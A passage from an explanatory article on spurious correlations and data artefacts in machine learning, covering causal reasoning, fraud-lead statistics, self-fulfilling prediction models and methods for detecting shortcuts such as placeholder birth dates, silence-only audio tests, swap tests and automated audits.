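| "Nobody" or "never"; contradiction | Crowd workers negated captions | Yes | Only in text written the same way | Often changes the correct label |
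| Answer length; raters' choice | Raters tended to choose longer answers | Yes | While raters keep that preference | Can win votes without improving the answer |

Whether a feature is useful for prediction depends on the third and fourth columns, and whether it is a cause depends on the last. A feature can have either property without the other. The hour of a blood test predicts survival without affecting it, while removing a chest drain could do harm even though the drain doesn't help diagnose new patients.

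The sentence pairs are an awkward case because the word "nobody" does affect the label. Changing it to "somebody" can turn a contradiction into an entailment. The artefact is only how often the crowd workers used "nobody" when writing contradictions.

### Four causal diagrams

As a causal diagram, the pseudo claims look like this:

fraud → state's verdict → altered birth date

Changing the date affects nothing earlier in the chain, and a claim without a verdict cannot have an altered date.

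For the X-rays, a third factor influences both the feature and the outcome:

metal letter ← hospital → pneumonia label

The arrow on the right stands for differences in patients and labelling, because having an X-ray at a particular hospital does not cause pneumonia.

Selection links two things that do not influence each other:

birth year → has an encyclopaedia article ← gender

Birth year and gender are unrelated in the population but correlate among people with articles. Restricting the data to those people therefore creates a spurious correlation, whereas restricting it to one hospital removes one. An analyst has to know which causal diagram applies before deciding what to hold constant.

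The asthma case has two paths from the feature to the outcome:

asthma → intensive care → lower risk of death

asthma → higher risk of death

The second arrow is an assumption, but a reasonable one for a lung disease. In the records, the benefit of intensive care outweighed any harm from the asthma. If a hospital stops giving the extra care because the predicted risk is low, only the harmful path remains.

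### Observing a feature and changing it

Statisticians write P(Y | A) for the chance of outcome Y among cases that have feature A. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the notation P(Y | do(A)) for the chance of Y if somebody intervenes to give every case feature A and changes nothing else. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that the intervention removes the causal arrows leading into A and preserves the other mechanisms.

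The two quantities can be very different. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which one common cause fully determines both A and Y:

P(Y | A) = 1

P(Y | do(A)) = *p*

Here *p* is how often the common cause occurs. The eight invented loan records fit this pattern. All three customers with the placeholder date defaulted, so P(default | placeholder) is 100%. Writing 1 January 1900 in all eight records would still leave three defaults, so P(default | do(placeholder)) is 37.5%.

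The invented unemployment claims give a similar result by a different mechanism. Of 10,000 closed claims, 1,000 were fraudulent, and staff had changed the birth date on 900 of those, so every claim with the altered date was fraudulent. There would still be 1,000 frauds if someone restored the true date on all 900, or if someone wrote 1 January 1900 on every claim. P(fraud | do(altered date)) is therefore 10%, the same as for claims in general.

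When the common cause is known, it is sometimes possible to calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out. Let *u* stand for the hospital:

P(Y | A) = sum over hospitals of P(Y | A, *u*) × P(*u* | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = sum over hospitals of P(Y | A, *u*) × P(*u*)

The formulas differ only in how much weight each hospital gets. Suppose two hospitals each take 1,000 X-rays. At one, 30% of patients have pneumonia and 90% of images show a certain metal letter. At the other, 2% have pneumonia and 10% of images show the letter. Within each hospital, the letter has nothing to do with the disease. Then

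P(pneumonia | letter) = 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 27.2%

P(pneumonia | do(letter)) = 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 16%

Images without the letter have a pneumonia rate of 4.8%, so the letter looks very informative. Adding the letter to every image would leave the overall pneumonia rate at 16%.

This calculation relies on assumptions that the data may not satisfy. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe two of the assumptions needed to estimate a decision's effect. The first is that the analyst has measured every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome. The second, called overlap, is that people of every kind have some chance of each decision. The pneumonia records don't satisfy overlap because hardly any patients with asthma stayed out of intensive care, and adding more records from the same hospitals would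 not fix this.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same distinction. Boxers rarely wear glasses, so someone who boxes probably has decent eyesight, but boxing lessons are unlikely to improve anyone's vision. Sending short-sighted people to boxing classes would cause a distribution shift, and the prediction would fail for them.

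### Why an odd date can still be a good lead

An investigator deciding which claims to check needs only P(fraud | odd date), so it does not matter that the date causes nothing. Bayes' rule shows how much the date should change the investigator's mind:

odds of fraud given the date = odds of fraud beforehand × P(date | fraud) / P(date | genuine claim)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an odd birth date is already on the claim when it arrives. It appears on 2% of fraudulent claims, perhaps because some impostors don't know their victim's birthday, and on 0.1% of genuine ones, because of typing errors. The likelihood ratio is 20. Here is what happens with 100,000 claims at two different base rates of fraud:

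| | 10% of claims are fraudulent | 1% of claims are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims with the odd date | 200 | 20 |
| Genuine claims with the odd date | 90 | 99 |
| All claims with the odd date | 290 | 119 |
| Share of these claimants who are innocent | 31% | 83% |
| Frauds found by checking as many claims at random | 29 | about 1 |

The date is a useful lead at both base rates. When fraud is rare, checking the 119 flagged claims finds 20 frauds, while checking 119 random claims would find about one. But 99 of the 119 claimants are innocent, so an agency that treated the date as proof would be wrong about five times out of six. And 98% of the frauds have ordinary dates, so an ordinary date is hardly any evidence of innocence.

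The likelihood ratio depends on how people fill in the field. Suppose the agency introduces an online form that enters the same date when an applicant skips the question, adding it to another 0.9% of both fraudulent and genuine claims. The date now appears on 2.9% of fraudulent claims and 1% of genuine ones, so the ratio falls from 20 to 2.9. Fraud is as common as before, but the share of flagged claimants who are innocent rises to 76% at the higher base rate and 97% at the lower one.

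A change in practice can also make the ratio look far too high. If staff write the odd date on half of the other frauds after finding them, it will appear on 51% of fraudulent closed claims and still only 0.1% of genuine ones. An analyst using closed claims would calculate a ratio of 510, but the ratio for newly filed claims on the old form would still be 20.

If two signs of fraud each have a ratio of 20, their combined ratio is 400 only if they are independent among fraudulent claims and among genuine ones. The U.S. Department of Labor notes in its 2021 letter on identity checks that honest claimants may share an internet address because they use computers at a library, a legal aid office or a job centre. If people there also tend to skip the birth date, perhaps because they are in a hurry, then using a shared computer leads to both signs, and multiplying the ratios overstates the evidence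 of fraud. The department encourages states to identify such shared addresses and stop counting them as signs of fraud.

### What an investigator may infer

An odd value is a reason to check the record and to ask how the field was filled in. It seldom justifies more than that on its own:

| Observation | Reasonable inference | Claim that needs other evidence | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
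| A claimant's recorded age is 120 | The claim deserves a check | This person committed fraud | Identity documents, wage records and the claimant's own account |
| Thousands of records share one birth date | A person or program probably filled in the field | These are thousands of new frauds | The staff who run the system, and a log of when each date changed |
| Patients with asthma die less often of pneumonia | Doctors may treat them differently, or they may seek care sooner | Asthma protects against pneumonia, or these patients can safely go home | Outcomes for similar patients under different care |
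| A model finds pneumonia accurately at one hospital | The images contain something that predicts the label | The model recognises the disease | Results from hospitals with different equipment and patients |

US unemployment law distinguishes a lead from a finding. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) covers computer matches, such as a claimant's name turning up in a national list of people who have started new jobs. The state must verify the information independently, tell the claimant about it and give the claimant a chance to respond before deciding that it overpaid. It may not suspend payments because of a match alone. According to the letter, fraud decisions may not be automated because they involve judging credibility and intent.

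The 2021 letter includes similar reasoning about other signs. A bank's decision to return a payment does not by itself show that the claimant was overpaid or committed fraud. A claimant's failure to answer the state's questions does not establish an overpayment either, although the state can stop paying benefits until the claimant replies.

These procedures take time and can delay action against real impostors. The likelihood-ratio example suggests they are still worthwhile, because with a base rate of 1%, skipping them would mean penalising about five honest people for each fraud found.

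### The case for prediction without causes

Some economists argue that many decisions need no causal knowledge. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two people making decisions about rain. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella, which requires only a forecast.

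They express the difference with a derivative. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision. For an umbrella, this benefit depends on whether it rains, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. This term is zero for an umbrella because umbrellas do not affect rain. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

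Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it does little good for a patient who dies soon afterwards. The researchers used the records of 98,090 patients in Medicare, the US health insurance programme that mainly covers older people. About 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. The researchers trained a model on two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 features from insurance claims made before the operation, and tested it on the rest.

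Among the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period, according to the paper's table. (The text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits the paper's other numbers better.) The researchers then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible patients at moderate risk. Across Medicare, this would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year but delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

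None of the 3,305 features has to be a cause of death for this to work, so even an artefact such as the hour of an earlier blood test could be acceptable. The argument is sound for this example because the researchers chose it and set it up carefully. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself might have caused, and used only information available before the operation. They also checked whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. The example is still approximate, because some patients may have needed surgery for a fracture, and operating on a fracture might affect survival.

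The argument depends on several conditions, and many of the cases in the first table break at least one:

| Condition | Cases that meet it | Cases that break it |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses only information available at the time of the decision | Hour of a blood test | Altered birth dates; chest drains in new patients |
| New cases come from the same distribution as the training data | Hour of a blood test, while routines stay the same | Patient numbers in a new range; metal letters at another hospital |
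| The decision does not affect the outcome being predicted | Planning hospital beds; an insurer's forecast | Using the asthma prediction to send patients home |
| The recorded outcome is the one that matters | Death after joint replacement | Height scores calculated from guessed birth months; raters' choice of longer answers |

Kleinberg and colleagues mention another threat to stability, which is that people change their behaviour as regulators change the algorithms that select whom to monitor. If impostors learn that a state checks claims dated 1 January 1900, they can enter a more ordinary date.

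The 2015 paper gives little attention to the condition about the recorded outcome. Two of its co-authors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, took it up in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They warn that health data measure both the outcome and the features imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes an example from the legal scholar Julian Nyarko and two colleagues. Health programmes often choose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, because costs are easier to measure than need. But white patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick Black patients, so their costs are higher. The researchers trained one model with 150 features and another with 128, and the smaller model selected more patients with high medical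 need and more Black patients. Adding features that mainly help to predict costs can therefore make a model worse at identifying the patients who most need care.

### When the decision changes the outcome

The hardest cases for the prediction view are those where people act on the forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues include bail among their examples, since a judge deciding whether to detain someone before trial needs to predict whether that person would commit a crime if released. Liu and colleagues point out that courts use the same risk scores to assign supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or help from a counsellor. A risk forecast does not show whether supervision would reduce a person's risk, do nothing, or lead to more recorded violations of its conditions.

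They distinguish two rules for deciding who should get an intervention. Y(0) is a person's outcome without it, Y(1) the outcome with it, X the person's recorded features and *t* a threshold. For a bad outcome such as death, the rules are

by risk: intervene if E[Y(0) | X] > *t*

by benefit: intervene if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > *t*

E means the average among people with those features. Ordinary training data often give neither quantity, because past decisions have already affected the outcomes. In the invented pneumonia example, patients with asthma have a 20% risk of death without intensive care, and intensive care lowers that risk by 15 percentage points. A model trained on the records learns only their 5% death rate with intensive care.

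Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to choose people by risk, such as wanting to help the neediest even if others would benefit more. That is a choice about values, and it still requires estimating the risk each person would face without help.

Good accuracy after a model goes into use does not show that the model is helping. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to it.

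With invented numbers for 100 patients in each group, the result could look like this:

| | Alive after six months, when everyone gets radiotherapy | Alive after six months, when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's score improves because the gap between the groups has grown. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude the model was working well.

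If a hospital used the asthma model to send patients home, the model's accuracy would probably fall, which would make the harm easier to notice. But accuracy can also fall when a model correctly identifies patients at high risk and doctors then save them, because its predictions of death turn out wrong.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed rates. In their simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, so it doesn't directly cover more complicated models. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend a trial that gives it to some randomly chosen caregivers and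 not to others, then compares how their patients fare.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, arguing that decision systems built to maximise predictive accuracy should be presumed illegitimate unless the developer can show how they avoid a set of recurring flaws. The joint-replacement study shows that prediction can sometimes be defended case by case, but the researchers had to think about what surgery causes to make that defence.

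### Evidence from new places

The best evidence for the prediction view comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, a 2024 conference paper in which Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features make models more reliable in new settings. For each of 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they trained some models only on features that almost certainly influence the outcome and others on every available feature. They then tested the models on groups that were not in the training data.

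The models with all the features were more accurate in all 16 tasks, on both familiar and unfamiliar groups. Even adding effects of the outcome helped. In the diabetes task, these included high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. Models trained with methods meant to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary models.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examined three of the tasks where the causal models did especially badly. Many of the non-causal features kept nearly the same relationship to the outcome in the new groups, while several of the supposedly causal ones did not. Either those features had been misclassified as causal or unmeasured confounders were affecting them. Nastl and Hardt had said that their results contradict the idea that causal theory's assumptions hold in data like these,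 but not the theory itself.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial example. In a version with one feature of each kind, the outcome is

*y* = *x* + *s* × *r* + noise

Here *x* is a cause, *r* is a non-causal feature, and *s* is 1 in the training data. If *x*, *r* and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the average squared errors are:

| Link between *r* and the outcome in new data | Model using *x* and *r* | Model using only *x* |
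|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (*s* = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Gone (*s* = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (*s* = −1) | 5 | 2 |

Machlanski and colleagues tested the unchanged and reversed cases and found the same ordering. The example shows what could happen but not how often. Results from the 16 real tasks suggest that useful non-causal features are often stable enough to keep. Artefacts are less likely to be stable, because a new form, scanner or hospital routine can remove the link at once. To judge which row of the table applies, a developer needs to know how people record the data and whether they are about to change their method.

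## Finding artefacts in data and in trained models

Some artefacts show up in the data before anyone trains a model. A placeholder birth date, for example, often makes one date far too common. *Detecting contaminated birthdates using generalized additive models* (Luo, Gallagher and colleagues, 2014) used this excess to search for placeholders in an Australian database of controlled-drug prescriptions. The database covered about 40,000 people born between the 1890s and the 2010s, with records from more than 3,000 pharmacies.

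### Birth dates that are too common

The method first estimates how many people in the database should have each birth date *d*:

log λ(*d*) = *s*₁(*d*) + *w*(*d*) × *s*₂(*d*)

Here λ(*d*) is the expected number of people. The smooth curve *s*₁ follows the seasons and slower changes such as the post-war baby boom. The term *w*(*d*) is 1 at weekends and 0 on other days. The term *s*₂ is a second smooth curve for the gradual fall in weekend births as hospitals scheduled more deliveries on weekdays. Public holidays can get the same correction.

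The method then assumes that the actual number of people with each date follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. If *N* people have the date, the chance of a count at least that high is

P = sum over *k* = *N*, *N* + 1, … of λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

Luo and colleagues flagged a date when this chance was below about one in 10,000.

Suppose the smooth curve gives 2.5 people for 1 January 1970 and the holiday correction multiplies this by 0.8, so λ = 2. If 12 people in the database have that birth date, P is about 0.0000014, and the method flags the date. It would also flag the date with ten people (P = 0.00005), but not with nine (P = 0.00024).

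A specialist had already identified 58 false dates in the real database. The method flagged 59 dates, of which 51 were on the specialist's list and eight were false alarms. According to the paper's table, the method found 88% of the errors and a standard time-series model found 53%, though the paper's text gives different counts.

Some of the false alarms may have been real errors, because Luo and colleagues did not know how the specialist had made the list or whether it was complete. Five of the eight dates were clearly too common, perhaps because some patients had several entries. The other three, in 2006 and 2007, implied that dozens of children aged about six were taking controlled drugs.

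False dates made the database appear to show clusters of five-year-olds and ten-year-olds among long-term users of the opioid oxycodone. The age distribution looked much more plausible after the researchers removed the records with flagged dates, though a few young patients still needed investigation.

The method missed seven false dates. One of them, 1 January 2011, had too few patients to stand out. Four were in 2001, close to extremely common false dates that had probably raised the expected curve. Luo and colleagues thought that removing the large peaks and refitting the curve would reveal these four.

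Errors that are rare or scattered are much harder to find this way. In the invented example, five false entries added to two genuine ones make seven, which has a probability of 0.0045 and would not be flagged. If clerks guess a different date for each person, there may be no unusually common date to find. The method also can't show which records with a flagged date are false. About two of the 12 people recorded as born on 1 January 1970 probably were born that day.

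### Checking a field's history

Counting dates does not explain why one is common. The date 1 January 1900, for example, meant different things on Ohio's voter roll and in the invented unemployment claims. An analyst therefore needs to know who or what entered the value, when, and whether anyone changed it after the outcome was known.

In the Australian database, one pharmacy program filled empty fields with a default date that changed whenever the software was updated. Another pharmacy system mixed up patients' birth dates with the dates they received their drugs. An analyst who knew when each pharmacy had updated its software could account for several peaks at once.

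Here is an invented change log for one unemployment claim:

| Date | Change made by | Birth date after the change | Verdict at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Claimant, on the online form | 3 August 1971 | None |
| 20 May | Investigator | 3 August 1971 | Fraud |
| 21 May | Program that creates pseudo claims | 1 January 1900 | Fraud |

Only the first row is safe for training a model that assesses new claims. With a log like this for every claim, the analyst can restore the original dates and check whether they still predict fraud.

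Many systems overwrite old values without keeping a log, so the only evidence may be old backups, earlier versions of the form and the staff who use the system. Original documents can also be hard to get. Doctors wrote the Australian prescriptions by hand, and the paper copies were in archives, but Luo and colleagues considered it impractical to find and check them.

### Predicting from part of the input

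In images and sound recordings, an artefact usually has no separate field to audit. Researchers can instead train a model on only a part of the input that should not contain the answer, to see whether it can predict the answer anyway. They have done this with questions about chest X-rays, leaving out the X-rays, and can do the same with the silences in speech recordings.

The Pitt corpus, which more than 500 papers had cited, contains recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) joined the silent parts of each recording and trained a classifier on them. It detected Alzheimer's with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for a classifier trained on the full recordings. With silences from Mandarin recordings of the same task, accuracy was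 only 57.3%, no better than chance.

The researchers then removed steady background noise from the Pitt recordings and evened out the volume. Accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings, which is strong evidence that the classifiers had been using recording conditions to predict the diagnosis. The researchers also trained a classifier on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's voice alone. It still identified the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time.

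Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, ran similar tests on five other collections. These are the results for one of their three ways of representing sound, as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a speech disorder | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 |
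| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |

This evidence is weaker than the Pitt result. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so a test set containing a fifth of them has three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of participants were not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. Some quiet speech may also have remained in the silences, because the software initially counted a sound as speech only above a fairly high confidence threshold. The UCLASS result is more convincing. It shows that the recording site can be identified from silence, which would be a problem in any collection where patients and healthy people attended different sites.

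If a model scores well when given only a part of the input that has no legitimate information about the answer, the data contain a potential shortcut, but a model given the whole input may not use it. Jouaiti and Ma say that their results neither identify the source of the clues nor prove that all of the classifiers' performance comes from them.

A low score doesn't rule out an artefact either. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, warn that recording conditions may correlate with the diagnosis in the spoken parts even when the silences show no such correlation. They also recommend comparing a speech model with one given only information such as the speaker's age and sex, since the speech model could infer those from the voice.

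### Removing or swapping the suspected feature

A more direct way to find out whether a trained model uses a feature is to change that feature in the input and see whether the prediction changes. Intervening on a model's input is usually much easier than intervening on the world. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the metal letters on chest X-rays.

*UNMASK* automates the test for text. A language model rewrites an example to remove a pattern, such as the word "never", while trying to preserve the correct label, and another language model checks the result. The effect on the classifier is

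Δ*p* = probability of the label after the edit − probability before the edit

A clearly negative average means the classifier was relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten tested patterns that correlated with labels in the MultiNLI sentence pairs, and RoBERTa relied on six.

The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". This was one of the strongest correlations in the data, but neither model relied on it. A correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses it, but doesn't prove that the model does.

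Edits can change more than the suspected feature. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. When an example contained several patterns, *UNMASK* usually removed them together, so the measured effect can overstate each pattern's contribution.

Researchers can also compare natural examples with and without the feature. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained one sound classifier on bird clips that always contained wind. They scored it by averaging its accuracy on bird clips and its accuracy on all other clips. The score was 0.889 when the bird clips in the test set contained wind and 0.713 when they did not.

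That drop probably overstates the shortcut, because a classifier trained without wind also did better on the windy clips (0.845, compared with 0.762), which may have been easier. There is better evidence of a shortcut in a classifier trained on sounds of liquid that always came with women's speech. Its score fell from 0.847 to 0.579 without the speech, while a classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on both sets.

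### Testing on data from another source

Ferrer and colleagues recommend testing a model on a separate data collection, which can reveal an artefact even if nobody suspected the feature behind it, as they would need to before swapping it. Liu, Feng and colleagues first became suspicious of the Pitt corpus because their method was 97.2% accurate on it but only about 80% accurate on similar collections. This led them to test the silences in the recordings.

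Accuracy can fall on outside data without any artefact, because the new cases are harder or the label has a different meaning, as it did when Mount Sinai used a broader definition of pneumonia. Even when an artefact is the cause, the fall does not identify it. A good score on outside data is weak reassurance if that data contains the same artefact, as data from different hospitals does with chest drains.

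### Why heat maps can miss an unsuspected artefact

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps, such as the saliency maps in the COVID-19 study, can reveal artefacts that nobody knows to look for. They planted artefacts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

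They confirmed that a model relied on the artefact by calculating a spurious score. They took images without the artefact that the model had assigned to other classes, then added the artefact:

spurious score = images that moved to the artefact's class / all images tested

If adding the tag moved 180 of 200 X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score would be 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact and class.

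When the researchers knew about the tag and supplied an image containing it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. But a heat map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, and someone who does not suspect the tag has no reason to look for tagged images. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it, because blur is not a distinct object that stands out on the map.

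The heat maps also highlighted the tag in normal models, which did not rely on it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a swap test, but it does not prove that the model uses the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw heat maps. Others saw the most influential training images, or scores for how much the model relied on concepts chosen in advance. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a planted artefact:

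| Explanation shown | Participants not warned about artefacts | Participants warned about artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only the warned participants who saw concept scores tended to reject the classifier. Concept scores require someone to choose the right concept to test, so they don't solve the problem of finding artefacts that nobody suspects. The study covered only images and some of the methods available in 2022.

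### How few examples can teach a network a pattern

An artefact can affect a model even when it is too rare for anyone to notice. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images from one class in three standard collections of 50,000 or 60,000 images. They added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

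The strongest pattern was random noise across the whole image, and one to three images marked with it were enough to raise this count significantly. Small marks in one place generally had less effect. Ordinary test accuracy hardly changed. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3% across all the networks, so a developer could not have detected the problem from that score.

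Yang and colleagues also tested natural backgrounds. They removed every picture with a certain background, such as autumn scenery, from the training data, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, the ten pictures significantly affected how the network classified other objects against that background. They cite an earlier case in which a single training photograph of Tony Blair with a pink background made the model more likely to identify anyone against a pink background as Blair.

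Searching the data for unusually common values often misses such patterns. A swap test could expose one, but only if someone thought to try it.

### Automated searches for shortcuts

Several recent methods try to find artefacts that nobody has identified beforehand. *UNMASK* gives a language model unlabelled examples and asks it to propose patterns, written as short programs. The method then checks which patterns correlate with a label in one part of the data, repeats the check on another part, and tests whether the classifier uses those patterns.

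Annotators had marked eight demographic groups in a collection of online comments, and *UNMASK* found patterns involving six of them without seeing the annotations. A simpler search for the ten words most associated with a label found only insults. But *UNMASK* can find only shortcuts that a short program can express, which rules out shortcuts such as a writing style.

Bolaños and colleagues searched for shortcuts in five audio classifiers. They extracted the moments of sound that most influenced each classifier, had six audio models describe them, and kept the concepts shared by at least three models' descriptions. Four of the five classifiers had learned a shortcut. The method clearly identified three of these shortcuts, such as laughter in a classifier for applause. The fourth was wind, which the method described only as a "continuous sound".

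It correctly reported no clock sounds for the fifth classifier, which had trained on dogs and clocks but had not learned the shortcut. But it described some dog noises as sneezing and some applause as an explosion, so a person would still need to listen to the clips.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies models that rank images by how well they match a phrase. Its method uses captioning software to describe every image, then compares how often a feature appears among the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection. In one model, searching for "good" among photographs of faces favoured smiling people.

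The captions can contain errors without hiding the direction of such a preference. If the captioner mentions a smile in a share α of smiling faces and a share β of other faces, then on average

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true excess of 20 percentage points would appear as 14 points. This assumes that the captioner has the same error rates on the top-ranked images as on the others, which may not hold.

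When Parent and colleagues repeated a search on a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction as before. The features they found also predicted which images the model would rank highly, with an average AUC of 0.93. Neither figure measures how many of the associations were artefacts, and a person still has to judge that.

Interpretability researchers look for shortcuts in a model's internal activity. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into thousands of features that ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) initially found the tool promising for detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

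Having so many features also creates false leads. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that many features will appear to correlate with any target by chance. Among 16,000 unrelated features, about 160 would pass a test with a 1% false-positive rate. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting spurious correlations is still a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

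Language models can also audit another model by querying it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of an established risk factor, which is how the asthma rule would look to a doctor. Others made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup or added an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

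OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could choose inputs and see the model's predictions for them, but nothing else. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%), and an audit typically took 16 minutes. A purpose-built program found all 24 flaws, but its developers, unlike GPT-6 Astra, knew which kinds to look for.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% of those failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something that was in the model but too small to count. In 15% of the 1,089, the researchers could not find what the report described in the model.

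Liu and Yang also asked for relationships in the models that doctors would not expect. The eight unaltered models yielded 601, and 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that passed a check against the training data, the share was 33%, about the same as the 30% for relationships that came from an ordinary statistical search and passed the same check.

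## Correcting data and training to reduce reliance on artefacts

When an artefact comes from a data field, correcting the field is usually easier than changing how a model trains. In the loan file, the lender can start by replacing 1 January 1900 with an empty value. The placeholder makes three customers appear to be 126 years old at the end of 2026, which raises the average age in the file to 77. The five customers with real birth dates have an average age of about 48.

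### What a missing-value flag does

Many kinds of model need a number in every field. Developers therefore often fill the gap with the average and add a missing-value flag, a separate column that records whether the true value was missing. Four of the loans would then look like this:

| Loan | Age | Birth date missing? | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | no | no |
| 2 | 48 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 38 | no | no |
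| 5 | 48 | yes | yes |

The model no longer treats anyone as 126 years old, but it can still use the shortcut. Predicting default whenever the flag is "yes" gets all eight loans right, as the date rule did, and will fail in the same way once telephone clerks start recording birth dates. However, developers can see the flag, so they can swap its value to test whether the model uses it, or delete it without losing the ages.

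Whether to keep the flag depends on why values are missing and whether that will change. A flag showing that a blood test wasn't ordered may be worth keeping while doctors' habits stay the same. The lender's flag depends on one piece of software, so it could stop being useful if that software changes.

Deleting the flag may not be enough, because a flexible model can pick out the customers whose age is exactly the average. Filling each gap with an age drawn at random from the other customers prevents this but gives some people the wrong age. Other columns, such as the time of the application, could still identify telephone customers.

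A flag can also record the reason a value is missing, such as "not asked" or "replaced after a fraud finding". A reason entered after the verdict is leakage, so the training data must exclude it and every other feature recorded after the outcome. Accuracy on old records will then fall, but the higher accuracy would not have carried over to new cases.

### Why deleting a spurious feature can lower accuracy

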